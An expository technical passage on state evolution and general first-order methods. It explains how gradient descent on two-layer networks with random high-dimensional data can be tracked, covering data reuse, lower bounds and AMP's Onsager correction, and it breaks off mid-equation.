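# State evolution and general first-order methods for tracking gradient descent in high-dimensional neural networks

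## Predicting gradient descent on a random dataset

Gradient descent is the basic method for training a neural network. It computes how the average error on the training data changes with each weight, moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The error is not a convex function of the weights, so standard optimization theory does not guarantee which weights the procedure will reach or how well the network will perform during training.

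When a random dataset has many training samples and many input features, the training and test errors after each step of gradient descent are nearly the same for every draw of the dataset. A small deterministic recursion called state evolution predicts these errors. It applies because gradient descent is a general first-order method, meaning an algorithm that uses the data matrix only by multiplying with it or its transpose.

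### The data, the network and the gradient step

The dataset has $n$ samples with $d$ input features each, and $\delta = n/d$ is the ratio of samples to features. The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the rows of an $n \times d$ data matrix $X$. Its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/d$, so every row has length close to 1.

Each input comes with a label. In a single-index model the label depends on the input through one projection, plus noise:

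$$y_i = \varphi(\langle x_i, \theta_* \rangle) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $\theta_*$ is an unknown vector of squared length about $d$, $\varphi$ is an unknown link function, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is independent of the inputs. Taking $\varphi(z) = z$ gives linear regression, and $\varphi(z) = z^2$ gives phase retrieval, where the labels do not depend on the sign of the projection. A multi-index model uses several projections instead of one. These models describe real data crudely, but they contain a hidden direction that a network has to find. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls the single-index version a standard sandbox for studying how shallow networks learn features.

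The network has two layers and width $q$:

$$f_W(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} a_j\, \sigma(\langle w_j, x \rangle).$$

The columns $w_1, \dots, w_q$ of the $d \times q$ matrix $W$ are the first-layer weights, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function (the activation), and the numbers $\langle w_j, x\rangle$ are the preactivations. For now only $W$ changes during training and the $a_j$ stay where they started. The squared loss and the gradient step are

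$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - f_W(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad W^{t+1} = W^t - \eta\, d\, \nabla L(W^t),$$

where $t$ counts steps, $\eta$ is the step size, and the starting point $W^0$ has entries of order one and is independent of $X$. This is full-batch gradient descent: every step uses all $n$ samples.

The factor $d$ is there because each entry of $\nabla L$ has size about $1/d$ under this scaling, and without it the weights would barely move. Many papers give the entries of $X$ variance 1 and shrink the weights by $\sqrt d$, in which case the factor disappears and $\eta$ keeps its value. (For a loss that sums over samples rather than averaging, the same change of scale turns a learning rate $\eta$ into $\eta/d$, as Fan and Wang (2026) note in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*.)

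The most important quantities after $t$ steps are the training error and the test error. The training error is the average of $(y_i - f_{W^t}(x_i))^2$ over the $n$ samples. The test error is the expected value of the same square for a new input and label from the same model, with $W^t$ fixed. The two can behave very differently. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a single neuron on noiseless phase retrieval with $d = 5000$ and $\delta = 17.5$, using the Huber loss in place of the squared loss. At first the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value, even though there were 87,500 samples for 5,000 weights. The neuron aligned with $\theta_*$ only later, and both losses then levelled off at about 0.6.

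### What it means to track the weights

State evolution does not predict the value of any particular weight. If one draws a second dataset and trains again, each weight lands somewhere else, but the histogram of the weights hardly changes. The predictions concern the histogram. Write $W_i^t$ for the $i$-th row of $W^t$, the $q$ weights attached to feature $i$. For a suitable test function $\psi$, the theorems take the form

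$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \psi(W_i^0, \dots, W_i^t) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\,\psi(\Theta^0, \dots, \Theta^t) \qquad \text{as } n, d \to \infty,$$

where $\Theta^0, \dots, \Theta^t$ are random vectors with only $q$ coordinates each. Montanari (2022), in the slides *Exact asymptotics and universality for gradient flows and other first order algorithms*, labels the left side an average over coordinates and the right side an expectation under the limiting process. The arrow means convergence in probability: for any tolerance, however small, the chance that the two sides differ by more than that tolerance goes to zero.

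Taking $\psi$ to be the squared difference between $W_i^t$ and $W_i^s$ gives the distance the weights travel between steps $s$ and $t$. If $\psi$ may also depend on the $i$-th coordinate of $\theta_*$, the product of that coordinate with a weight gives the overlap between a neuron and the hidden direction. A parallel statement holds for averages over the $n$ samples of functions of the preactivations and the labels, such as the training error.

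The test error takes one more step, and the step needs some vocabulary. A Gaussian vector is a random vector for which every weighted sum of the coordinates has a normal distribution. If its mean is zero, its covariance matrix, the table of expected products $\mathbb{E}[g_j g_k]$, fixes its distribution completely. Now take a new input with Gaussian entries and hold $W^t$ fixed. The $q$ preactivations and the projection on $\theta_*$ are all weighted sums of the same Gaussian entries, so together they form a Gaussian vector with $q+1$ coordinates. Its covariance matrix is

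$$M^t = \frac{1}{d}\,[\,W^t,\ \theta_*]^{\mathsf T}[\,W^t,\ \theta_*],$$

and every entry of $M^t$ is an average over the $d$ features. The test error is therefore a fixed function of a $(q+1)\times(q+1)$ matrix and the noise variance, whatever the size of $d$.

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if $|f(u) - f(v)| \le C|u - v|$ for some constant $C$. The hyperbolic tangent is Lipschitz on the whole line, but $z^2$ is not. Tracking proceeds one step at a time, and a Lipschitz map multiplies an approximation error by at most a constant, so an error that vanishes at one step also vanishes at the next. Squared errors are not Lipschitz, so theorems about them use pseudo-Lipschitz test functions $\psi$, for which $C$ may grow in proportion to $1 + |u| + |v|$, so $\psi$ can grow quadratically.

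The entries of $X$ need not be Gaussian, but they are usually sub-Gaussian. This means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable, in the sense that the probability that $|\sqrt d\, X_{ij}|$ exceeds $s$ is at most $2e^{-s^2/K^2}$ for some constant $K$. Coin flips with values $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ qualify, as does any bounded distribution after the same scaling. *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2021) proves convergence for independent, identically distributed sub-Gaussian entries, with the same limit for every such distribution.

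This result differs from the usual guarantee that gradient descent succeeds with high probability. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) points out that such guarantees are less useful for describing the precise transient behaviour of the iterates or the properties of the point they converge to, especially with noise. An exact answer requires stronger assumptions about the data.

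### Why reused data is difficult

At initialization, $W^0$ is independent of $X$, so with Gaussian inputs each row of $XW^0$ is a Gaussian vector with covariance $(W^0)^{\mathsf T}W^0/d$. This argument fails after one step because $W^1$ depends on $X$.

One can see exactly what goes wrong with a single neuron, $q = 1$ and $a_1 = 1$. Let $r_i^t = \langle x_i, w^t\rangle$ be the preactivation of sample $i$, and let $\ell_k = (\sigma(r_k^0) - y_k)\,\sigma'(r_k^0)$ be the derivative of sample $k$'s loss. Multiplying the gradient step by $x_i$ gives

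$$r_i^1 = r_i^0 - \frac{\eta}{\delta}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \langle x_i, x_k\rangle\, \ell_k .$$

The terms with $k \ne i$ are harmless. Their sum is the inner product of $x_i$ with a vector that depends only on the other samples, hence on nothing correlated with $x_i$. Together with $r_i^0$ it forms the preactivation $g_i$ that sample $i$ would have had if the first step had left it out, and $g_i$ is Gaussian once the other samples are fixed. The term with $k = i$ is another matter. Since $\|x_i\|^2 \approx 1$, it does not shrink as $d$ grows:

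$$r_i^1 \approx g_i - \frac{\eta}{\delta}\,\ell_i .$$

The extra term is a nonlinear function of the sample's own preactivation and label. It pushes the network's output on that sample toward its label. A new test input has only the Gaussian part, and this difference causes the gap between training and test error.

The size of the effect is easy to compute when there is nothing to learn. Let the labels be pure noise of variance $\tau^2$, let $\sigma(u) = u$, and start from $w^0 = 0$. After one step

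$$\text{training error} \to \tau^2\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{\delta}\Big)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{\delta}\Big], \qquad \text{test error} \to \tau^2\Big[1 + \frac{\eta^2}{\delta}\Big].$$

With two samples per feature and $\eta = 1/2$, the training error drops to about $0.69\,\tau^2$ while the test error rises to about $1.13\,\tau^2$. A calculation that treated $X$ as independent of $w^1$ would not predict the drop in training error.

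Later steps are harder to predict. When sample $i$ moves the weights at the first step, it changes the preactivation of every other sample by about $1/\sqrt d$. At the second step, these changes affect sample $i$ through $n$ inner products, also of size $1/\sqrt d$. The resulting contributions are all correlated with sample $i$'s original effect on the weights, and they add up to a total of order one. The preactivations at step $t$ therefore include such effects from every earlier step, and a correct prediction has to account for them.

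One-pass training avoids these problems because each step draws new samples and then discards them. The current weights depend only on past samples, so the new inputs are independent of them. If the inputs are Gaussian, the preactivations are therefore Gaussian at every step, and the current matrix $M^t$ is enough to determine the distribution of the next one. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (2024) derives this evolution for fresh batches, following equations that Saad and Solla introduced in 1995. There is also no train–test gap, because the error on a fresh batch, measured before the network trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of the test error. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) compares one-pass training with sample reuse in a simpler model and finds no gap with one pass and a growing gap with reuse.

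But stochastic gradient descent with one new sample per step can take at most $n$ steps before it runs out of fresh data. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, observe that several passes over the data help in most applications, even though they also bring overfitting. Kovačević and colleagues note that recent work on language models compares single-epoch with multi-epoch pretraining because the supply of text has become a constraint.

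Reusing data can also help gradient descent learn. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) compares the two procedures for a single neuron with $d = 5000$ and $n = 3d$, on labels given by the cubic $z^3 - 3z$ of the hidden projection. Gradient descent on one repeated batch had a clear overlap with $\theta_*$ after two steps, while the overlap stayed at zero with a new batch at each step. The extra term above causes this difference by carrying information about the label into the preactivation, where the second gradient step can use it. The simulations, averaged over 32 runs, followed the theoretical curves in both cases.

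### Why the proportional regime is the hard one

The results concern the proportional regime, in which $n$ and $d$ grow together and $n/d$ approaches a positive, finite constant $\delta$. Celentano and colleagues call this case "the richest (and most challenging)". The problem is simpler when $n/d$ tends to zero or infinity.

Suppose first that there are far more samples than features. In the formula for $r_i^1$, the sample's own term has size $1/\delta$ and the random fluctuation from the other samples has size $1/\sqrt\delta$, so both fade as $\delta$ grows. This leaves population gradient descent, which is gradient descent on the expected loss, and its path doesn't depend on the random dataset. Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that after any fixed number of steps the actual weights approach the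 population ones if $n$ and $d$ go to infinity first and $\delta$ afterwards, and that the gap between training and test error also closes. Much classical analysis relies on this closeness when it studies the shape of the expected loss and argues that the empirical loss looks the same, but at a fixed $\delta$ the two losses look different.

When there are far fewer samples than features, the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so gradient descent can correct the network's output on each sample with little effect on the others. In the pure-noise example, the network memorizes the labels in a single step with $\eta = \delta$, which leaves a training error of only $\delta\tau^2$ and a test error of $(1+\delta)\tau^2$. For most reasonable losses, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero) also reaches a global minimum quickly when $n/d \to 0$.

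Between these extremes, the sample's own term, the fluctuation from other samples and the population gradient are all of comparable size, so none can be dropped. Practical ratios of $n$ to $d$ often fall in this range. According to figures collected by Han and Imaizumi, the image classifier ResNet-152 trained on 1.3 million images with about 150,000 input features each, so $\delta$ is near 9. EfficientNet-B7 has about a million features, which puts $\delta$ near 1.3. These figures show that $n$ and $d$ can be of similar size in practice, but they don't show that the theorems apply, because pixels in a photograph are far from independent random entries.

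The width $q$ and the number of steps $t$ stay fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow, whereas infinite-width theories such as the neural tangent kernel let $q$ go to infinity. Results for large $t$ therefore take the limit in $n$ and $d$ first and then let $t$ grow, so they may not describe a run whose length increases with the dimension.

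## General first-order methods: gradient descent as repeated multiplication by the data matrix

Each step of gradient descent on a two-layer network uses the data matrix twice. Multiplying $X$ by the weights gives the preactivations, and multiplying $X^{\mathsf T}$ by the derivatives of the loss gives the gradient. The rest of the step is arithmetic on one sample or one feature at a time. In *The estimation error of general first order methods*, Celentano, Montanari and Wu (2020) defined a class of algorithms that follow this pattern and studied how well any of them can estimate a hidden parameter. They did not start from a cost function because there is no simple way to construct one whose minimizer is statistically optimal.

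### The definition

A general first-order method (GFOM) keeps two growing lists of matrices. The matrices $u^1, u^2, \dots$ have $n$ rows, one per sample, and $v^1, v^2, \dots$ have $d$ rows, one per feature. All of them have the same fixed number of columns. The algorithm extends the lists by

$$
\begin{aligned}
v^{t+1} &= X^{\mathsf T} F_t(u^1,\dots,u^t;\,y,\xi) + \bar F_t(v^1,\dots,v^t;\,\zeta),\\
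u^{t} &= X\, G_t(v^1,\dots,v^t;\,\zeta) + \bar G_t(u^1,\dots,u^{t-1};\,y,\xi),
\end{aligned}
$$

starting from $v^1 = X^{\mathsf T}F_0(y,\xi) + \bar F_0(\zeta)$. The vectors $\xi$ and $\zeta$ are independent of $X$ and hold whatever else the algorithm uses, such as a random starting point or a prior guess of $\theta_*$.

The functions $F_t$ and $\bar G_t$ may depend on everything computed so far on the sample side, and on the labels. The functions $G_t$ and $\bar F_t$ may depend on everything computed so far on the feature side, but not on the labels. All four can change from step to step, but none may depend on $X$. They are also row-separable, meaning that row $i$ of the output depends only on row $i$ of the inputs. The final estimate is also a row-wise function of $v^1,\dots,v^t$.

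The labels slightly complicate the analysis because they depend on $X$ through $X\theta_*$. Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*, handle this by having the sample-side functions take $X\theta_*$ and the label noise as inputs instead of $y$. The algorithm can't be run in this form because $\theta_*$ is unknown, but its iterates are the same. The labels then add one more multiplication by $X$, which the analysis can treat like the others.

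### Gradient descent, line by line

Take a generalized linear model first. Here the predictor depends on the input only through one projection $r = \langle x, w\rangle$, and a loss $\ell(r,y)$ compares it with the label. A single neuron with the squared loss is the case $\ell(r,y) = \tfrac12(\sigma(r)-y)^2$. Let $\ell'$ be the derivative in $r$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the average loss is $X^{\mathsf T}\ell'(Xw,y)/n$, with $\ell'$ acting on each sample separately. One step of gradient descent, including the factor $d$, therefore splits into two updates:

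$$
\begin{aligned}
u^t &= X w^t,\\
w^{t+1} &= w^t - X^{\mathsf T}\Big[\frac{\eta}{\delta}\,\ell'(u^t, y)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a GFOM with $w^t$ as $v$ (counting from 0 here and from 1 in the definition). Both $G_t$ and $\bar F_t$ return the latest weights, $\bar G_t$ is zero, and $F_t$ is $-\eta/\delta$ times the derivative of the loss. *State evolution beyond first-order methods I* (Celentano, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does the same conversion with $u$ holding the derivatives instead of the preactivations. Each gradient step then takes two rounds, the first changing only $u$ and the second only $v$.

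For the two-layer network with fixed output weights, the iterate is the $d\times q$ matrix $W^t$. The product $U^t = XW^t$ is an $n\times q$ matrix whose $i$-th row holds the $q$ preactivations of sample $i$. The loss on one sample is a function of that row and the label,

$$
\ell(r_1,\dots,r_q;\,y) = \frac12\Big(\sum_{k=1}^q a_k\sigma(r_k) - y\Big)^2,
$$

and its derivative with respect to $r_j$ is

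$$
D_j(r_1,\dots,r_q;\,y) = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^q a_k\sigma(r_k) - y\Big)\,a_j\,\sigma'(r_j).
$$

Let $D$ collect the $q$ derivatives in a row. The gradient step becomes

$$
U^t = XW^t,\qquad W^{t+1} = W^t - \frac{\eta}{\delta}\,X^{\mathsf T} D(U^t; y).
$$

The neurons interact because each $D_j$ contains the output of the whole network. But they interact only within one sample, and all of that sample's preactivations are in the same row, so $D$ is row-separable. This is why the definition allows several columns. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari prove their results with any sufficiently smooth function from $q+1$ numbers to $q$ numbers in place of $D$, so the update need not be the gradient of any function.

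The conversion fails if the output weights $a_j$ are also trained. Their gradient is an average over all samples, so after one step the update for sample $i$ depends on every other row of $XW$. Han and Imaizumi make this point for deeper layers in general.

### The symmetric form

Many later papers use a single list of vectors and a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix $A$. With $x_{<t}$ short for all the vectors computed before step $t$, the update is

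$$
x_t = A\,f_t(x_{<t}) + g_t(x_{<t}).
$$

*Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (Reeves, 2025) uses this form, and *Universality of first-order methods on random and deterministic matrices* (2026) also takes a symmetric matrix as input. The simplest example is power iteration for finding a leading eigenvector, where $f_t$ returns $x_{t-1}$ and $g_t$ is zero.

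A data matrix is rectangular, but it fits inside a symmetric one. Put $N = n+d$ and

$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & X\\ X^{\mathsf T} & 0\end{pmatrix},
\qquad
A\begin{pmatrix} p\\ s\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Xs\\ X^{\mathsf T}p\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Now store the feature vectors at odd steps and the sample vectors at even steps, padded with zeros:

$$
x_{2t-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ v^t\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_{2t} = \begin{pmatrix}u^t\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.
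$$

One iteration of the rectangular algorithm takes two steps of the symmetric one. At step $2t$, $f$ has zeros in its top block and $G_t(v^1,\dots,v^t;\zeta)$ in its bottom block. Multiplying by $A$ puts $XG_t$ in the top block, and $g$ adds $\bar G_t$ there. The next step puts $X^{\mathsf T}F_t$ in the bottom block and adds $\bar F_t$ to it.

In this embedding, the first $n$ rows follow different rules from the last $d$, so a theorem about the symmetric form must let the function vary with the row. The matrix also has two blocks of zeros, so its entries do not all have the same variance. *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods* (Han, 2024) allows both and obtains the rectangular results through this embedding. Reeves works with a symmetric Gaussian matrix that has no zero blocks and notes that the results extend to rectangular ones. One way to see this is to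 fill the zero blocks with independent Gaussian entries and have all later functions ignore the coordinates that contain the extra products.

### What else belongs to the class

Momentum adds $\beta(w^t - w^{t-1})$ to the gradient step. Since $\bar F_t$ may depend on all earlier iterates, adding momentum changes only $\bar F_t$ and needs no extra multiplication by the data matrix. Nesterov's method evaluates the gradient at an extrapolated point, which changes $G_t$ as well. Weight decay multiplies the old weights by a constant slightly below 1, and noisy gradient descent adds fresh noise through $\zeta$.

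Proximal gradient descent takes a little more rearranging. It minimizes a loss plus a penalty $\Omega(w)=\sum_i \Omega_1(w_i)$ by following each gradient step with the map

$$
\mathrm{prox}(z) = \arg\min_{x}\Big\{\tfrac12 (z-x)^2 + \gamma\,\Omega_1(x)\Big\}
$$

on every coordinate, where $\gamma$ depends on the step size. For the penalty $\Omega_1(x)=|x|$, the map moves $z$ toward zero by $\gamma$ and sets it to zero if $|z|\le\gamma$. The difficulty is that this function acts after the multiplication by $X^{\mathsf T}$, while in the definition the functions act before the multiplications. Han's solution is to store the vector $v^t$ from before the map and recover the weights as $w^t = \mathrm{prox}(v^t)$ when needed:

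$$
u^t = X\,\mathrm{prox}(v^t),\qquad v^{t+1} = \mathrm{prox}(v^t) - \frac{\eta}{\delta}X^{\mathsf T}\ell'(u^t,y).
$$

A penalty that couples the coordinates of $w$ gives a non-separable map. The original definition excludes such maps, but Reeves's version allows them if they are Lipschitz.

Stochastic gradient descent fits this framework if the batches are large. At every step, Han multiplies each sample's derivative by an independent random variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. These variables are independent of the data, so they can be included in $\xi$. Each batch then holds about $pn$ samples, a fixed fraction of the dataset. Updates that use one sample per step can be written in the same form, but a single pass then takes $n$ steps, which is more than the theorems here cover.

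Some methods in the class are not derived from a loss function. Celentano, Montanari and Wu give an example for sparse principal component analysis, where the task is to find a direction with few nonzero coordinates in a noisy matrix. The method is a power iteration that sets small coordinates to zero before each multiplication by $X^{\mathsf T}X$.

### Saddle updates

The proximal point method is outside the class. Suppose the training loss is $\rho(Xw)$ for a smooth, strongly convex function $\rho$ of the $n$ predictions. The method computes

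$$
w^{t+1} = \arg\min_w\Big\{\rho(Xw) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|w-w^t\|^2\Big\}.
$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^{t+1} = w^t - \alpha X^{\mathsf T}\nabla\rho(Xw^{t+1})$. This resembles a gradient step, but it takes the gradient at the new, still unknown point. Finding that point requires solving an optimization problem. For the squared loss $\rho(z)=\tfrac12\|z-y\|^2$, this requires inverting $I+\alpha X^{\mathsf T}X$, which a single pair of multiplications by $X$ and $X^{\mathsf T}$ cannot do.

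Celentano, Cheng and colleagues extended the class to methods like this one. They use the convex conjugate $\rho^*(u) = \max_z\{\langle u,z\rangle - \rho(z)\}$. Since $\rho$ is convex, one can recover it as $\rho(z) = \max_u\{\langle u,z\rangle-\rho^*(u)\}$, and substituting $z = Xw$ turns each step into

$$
\min_w\max_u\Big\{u^{\mathsf T}Xw - \rho^*(u) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|w-w^t\|^2\Big\}.
$$

The data matrix now appears only in the term $u^{\mathsf T}Xw$. A *saddle update* is any step of this kind,

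$$
(u^{t+1},v^{t+1}) = \text{the saddle point of}\quad u^{\mathsf T}Xv - \phi^u(u) + \phi^v(v),
$$

where $\phi^u$ and $\phi^v$ are smooth and strongly convex and may depend on earlier iterates from their own side. At the saddle point the derivatives vanish, so

$$
Xv^{t+1} = \nabla\phi^u(u^{t+1}),\qquad -X^{\mathsf T}u^{t+1} = \nabla\phi^v(v^{t+1}).
$$

A first-order update uses old iterates in the products $Xv$ and $X^{\mathsf T}u$, while a saddle update uses the new iterates, which must satisfy both update equations simultaneously. An algorithm may combine both types of update, and Celentano, Cheng and colleagues prove a state evolution for any such combination, with an error bound at finite $n$.

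Each subproblem must be convex, but the overall loss can be non-convex. For instance, the prox-linear method fits nonlinear least squares by linearizing the predictor around the current weights and solving the resulting regularized problem. It can be written as a saddle update when the link function is strictly increasing. Another example is regularized alternating minimization for phase retrieval, which alternates between guessing the missing signs and solving a least-squares problem.

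### A lower bound for every first-order method

The main theorem of Celentano, Montanari and Wu bounds how accurately any GFOM can estimate $\theta_*$ after $t$ iterations. They assume that the entries of $X$ are Gaussian, that the functions in the algorithm are Lipschitz, and that the coordinates of $\theta_*$ are independent draws of a random variable $\Theta$. The labels are $y_i = h(\langle x_i,\theta_*\rangle,\omega_i)$ with independent noise $\omega_i$. For simplicity, we also assume that $\Theta$ has mean zero and that there is no side information about $\theta_*$.

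Let $\mathrm{mmse}(\tau^2)$ be the smallest mean squared error with which one can estimate $\Theta$ from $\Theta+\tau G$, where $G$ is standard normal noise. With $\tau=\infty$ the observation is worthless and the error is $\mathbb E[\Theta^2]$. The recursion starts there, at $\tau_0=\infty$, and continues with

$$
m_s = \mathrm{mmse}(\tau_s^2),\qquad
\frac{1}{\tau_{s+1}^2} = \frac{\delta}{m_s}\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbb E[G_1\mid Y,G_0]^2\Big],
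$$

$$
Y = h\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb E[\Theta^2]-m_s}\;G_0 + \sqrt{m_s}\;G_1,\ \omega\Big),
$$

where $G_0$ and $G_1$ are independent standard normal variables. Here $G_0$ stands for the part of the projection $\langle x_i,\theta_*\rangle$ that the current estimate already explains, and $G_1$ for the part still unknown. The outer expectation is the fraction of the unknown part's variance that the label reveals. It lies between 0 and 1, and the factor $\delta$ counts the samples per feature.

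The theorem states that every GFOM estimate $\hat\theta^t$ satisfies

$$
\lim_{n,d\to\infty}\frac1d\|\hat\theta^t-\theta_*\|^2 \;\ge\; \mathrm{mmse}(\tau_t^2).
$$

A method with $t$ iterations multiplies by $X$ or $X^{\mathsf T}$ $2t-1$ times in total. Gradient descent started from zero needs no multiplication to compute its first preactivations, so $t$ steps count as $t$ iterations. If it starts from a random point, $t$ steps count as $t+1$ iterations.

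For linear regression with noise variance $\varsigma^2$, the recursion reduces to $\tau_{s+1}^2 = (\varsigma^2+m_s)/\delta$. With two samples per feature, $\varsigma^2 = 1/4$ and standard normal $\Theta$, the lower bound on the error is 0.385 after one iteration, 0.241 after two and 0.197 after three, and it levels off at 0.175. One step of gradient descent from zero attains the bound of 0.385 when the step size $\eta$ is about 0.62. Two steps with the best constant step size, about 0.65, reach 0.252, slightly above the bound.

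The bound is much more restrictive when the labels do not depend on the sign of the projection, as in phase retrieval. At the start $m_0=\mathbb E[\Theta^2]$, so $Y$ depends on $G_1$ alone. Positive and negative values of $G_1$ are equally likely given $Y$, so $\mathbb E[G_1\mid Y]=0$, $\tau_1$ is infinite again, and the recursion stays at its starting value. Without side information about $\theta_*$, no GFOM makes progress in a fixed number of iterations, whatever $\delta$ is. Training has to either run for a number of steps that grows with $d$ or start from a point already correlated with $\theta_*$.

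For the cubic labels $z^3-3z$ in the experiment of Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, the recursion moves in the first iteration. The average of $yz$ is zero, but $y$ still contains information about $z$, which a suitable nonlinear function of the labels can extract. The first gradient of the squared loss is linear in $y$ and doesn't capture this information, so gradient descent needed a second step on the same batch.

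The bound is also tight, meaning that for every $\varepsilon>0$ some GFOM comes within $\varepsilon$ of it. Bayes AMP does this, using a form of approximate message passing (AMP) whose nonlinear functions are conditional expectations. AMP is a GFOM with a correction term that makes its iterates approximately Gaussian.

No choice of loss, step size or momentum therefore lets gradient descent beat Bayes AMP with the same number of iterations. The comparison favours Bayes AMP because its functions use the true relation $h$ between projections and labels, which is unavailable when training a network. The regression theorem is also stated for iterates with a single column. A network of width $q$ can be simulated one column at a time, using at most $2q$ iterations per gradient step, so a bound still holds at a correspondingly later point in the recursion.

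Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Statistically Optimal First Order Algorithms*, measured the gap on noiseless phase retrieval with $d=400$ and $n=600$ or $1000$. Every algorithm started from the same spectral estimate, which is already correlated with $\theta_*$, and ran for ten iterations. Bayes AMP followed the theoretical optimum. Gradient descent, with its step size tuned by trial and error, stayed well below the optimum in correlation with $\theta_*$, as did the other GFOMs they tried. The prox-linear method came close to the optimum at $n=1000$, which does not contradict the theorem because each of its steps can involve many multiplications. Its ten steps took about 59 seconds, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for gradient descent.

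Montanari and Wu also gave a simpler proof of the theorem and extended it to non-Gaussian entries and, for Gaussian data, to non-separable functions. *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (2026) reports that AMP is also optimal among estimators that are fixed-degree polynomials in the data for the related problem of estimating a rank-one matrix from a noisy copy.

Both proofs first show that an AMP algorithm can reproduce any GFOM using the same number of multiplications by $X$. The GFOM's iterates are fixed functions of the AMP iterates and can be computed from them without using $X$ again. This holds for gradient descent, even though its iterates lack AMP's correction term.

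## State evolution for approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) uses the same random matrix at every step, yet its iterates behave like Gaussian vectors. Each step subtracts a combination of earlier vectors that cancels the bias from reusing the matrix. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced AMP in 2009 for recovering sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (Bayati and Montanari, 2010) gave the first rigorous proof of AMP's state evolution, for Gaussian matrices. The proof uses a conditioning technique that Erwin Bolthausen had presented at a workshop in 2009.

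### The iteration and its recursion

The symmetric case is the simplest. Let $A$ be a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix whose entries on and below the diagonal are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. The variance is $1/N$ off the diagonal and $2/N$ on it. The algorithm starts from a fixed vector $f_1$, and at step $t$ it applies a function $f_t$ to the earlier iterates $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$. With $f_t$ also standing for the resulting vector, the AMP iteration in the form used by Reeves is

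$$
x_t = A f_t - \sum_{s<t} b_{st}\, f_s .
$$

The sum is the Onsager correction. It depends only on earlier iterates, so AMP is a general first-order method.

Suppose for now that $f_t$ is row-separable. State evolution replaces the iterates by Gaussian vectors $z_1, z_2,\dots$ in $\mathbb R^N$ with mean zero. Different coordinates are independent, and within one coordinate the covariance between steps $s$ and $t$ is $\Sigma_{st}$. These covariances and the correction coefficients follow from

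$$
\Sigma_{st} = \frac1N\,\mathbb E\big\langle f_s(z_{<s}),\, f_t(z_{<t})\big\rangle,
\qquad
b_{st} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f_{t,i}}{\partial z_{s,i}}(z_{<t})\right].
$$

The calculation starts with $\Sigma_{11} = \|f_1\|^2/N$, which determines the distribution of $z_1$. That distribution gives $b_{12}$, $\Sigma_{12}$ and $\Sigma_{22}$, which determine the joint distribution of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and so on. The calculation doesn't require sampling the matrix $A$. If every $f_t$ uses only the latest iterate, all the coefficients except $b_{t-1,t}$ are zero, and the correction has a single term.

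### A small example

Let $f_1$ be the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$ and let every later $f_t$ return the latest iterate. Without a correction, this is power iteration, which computes $A\mathbf 1$, $A^2\mathbf 1$, $A^3\mathbf 1$ and so on.

Each coordinate of $A\mathbf 1$ is the sum of one row of $A$, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance close to 1. At the next step, coordinate $i$ is

$$
(A^2\mathbf 1)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}^2 + \sum_j\sum_{k\neq i} A_{ij}A_{jk}.
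$$

The $N$ squares each have mean about $1/N$, so they add up to about 1. The double sum has mean 0 and variance close to 1. Each coordinate of the plain second iterate therefore has mean 1 and second moment 2, whereas treating $A$ as independent of $A\mathbf 1$ would give mean 0 and second moment 1.

AMP removes the difference by subtracting a correction. The derivative of $f_2(x_1)=x_1$ is 1, so $b_{12}=1$ and the correction is the all-ones vector. This leaves $x_2 = A^2\mathbf 1 - \mathbf 1$, with mean 0 and variance 1. State evolution predicts the same variance, $\Sigma_{22} = \mathbb E\|z_1\|^2/N = 1$, and a covariance of $\Sigma_{12} = \mathbb E\langle \mathbf 1, z_1\rangle/N = 0$, so $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$ even though both come from the same matrix.

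The third iterate is $x_3 = Ax_2 - x_1 = (A^3-2A)\mathbf 1$, which again has variance 1 and no correlation with the earlier two. Power iteration instead gives $A^3\mathbf 1 = x_3 + 2x_1$, with variance $1+4=5$. One can check these numbers from the eigenvalues of $A$ alone, because $A$, $A^2-1$ and $A^3-2A$ are Chebyshev polynomials, which are orthogonal under the semicircle distribution of its eigenvalues. This method does not work when the iteration applies nonlinear functions.

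### Where the correction comes from

The same squares appear when $f_t$ applies a nonlinear scalar function $f$ to the latest iterate. Coordinate $i$ of $Af_t$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} f(x_{t-1,j})$. But $A_{ij}=A_{ji}$ has already been at work in $x_{t-1,j}$, where it multiplied $f_{t-1,i}$. Let $\tilde x_j$ be $x_{t-1,j}$ without that contribution. A first-order expansion gives

$$
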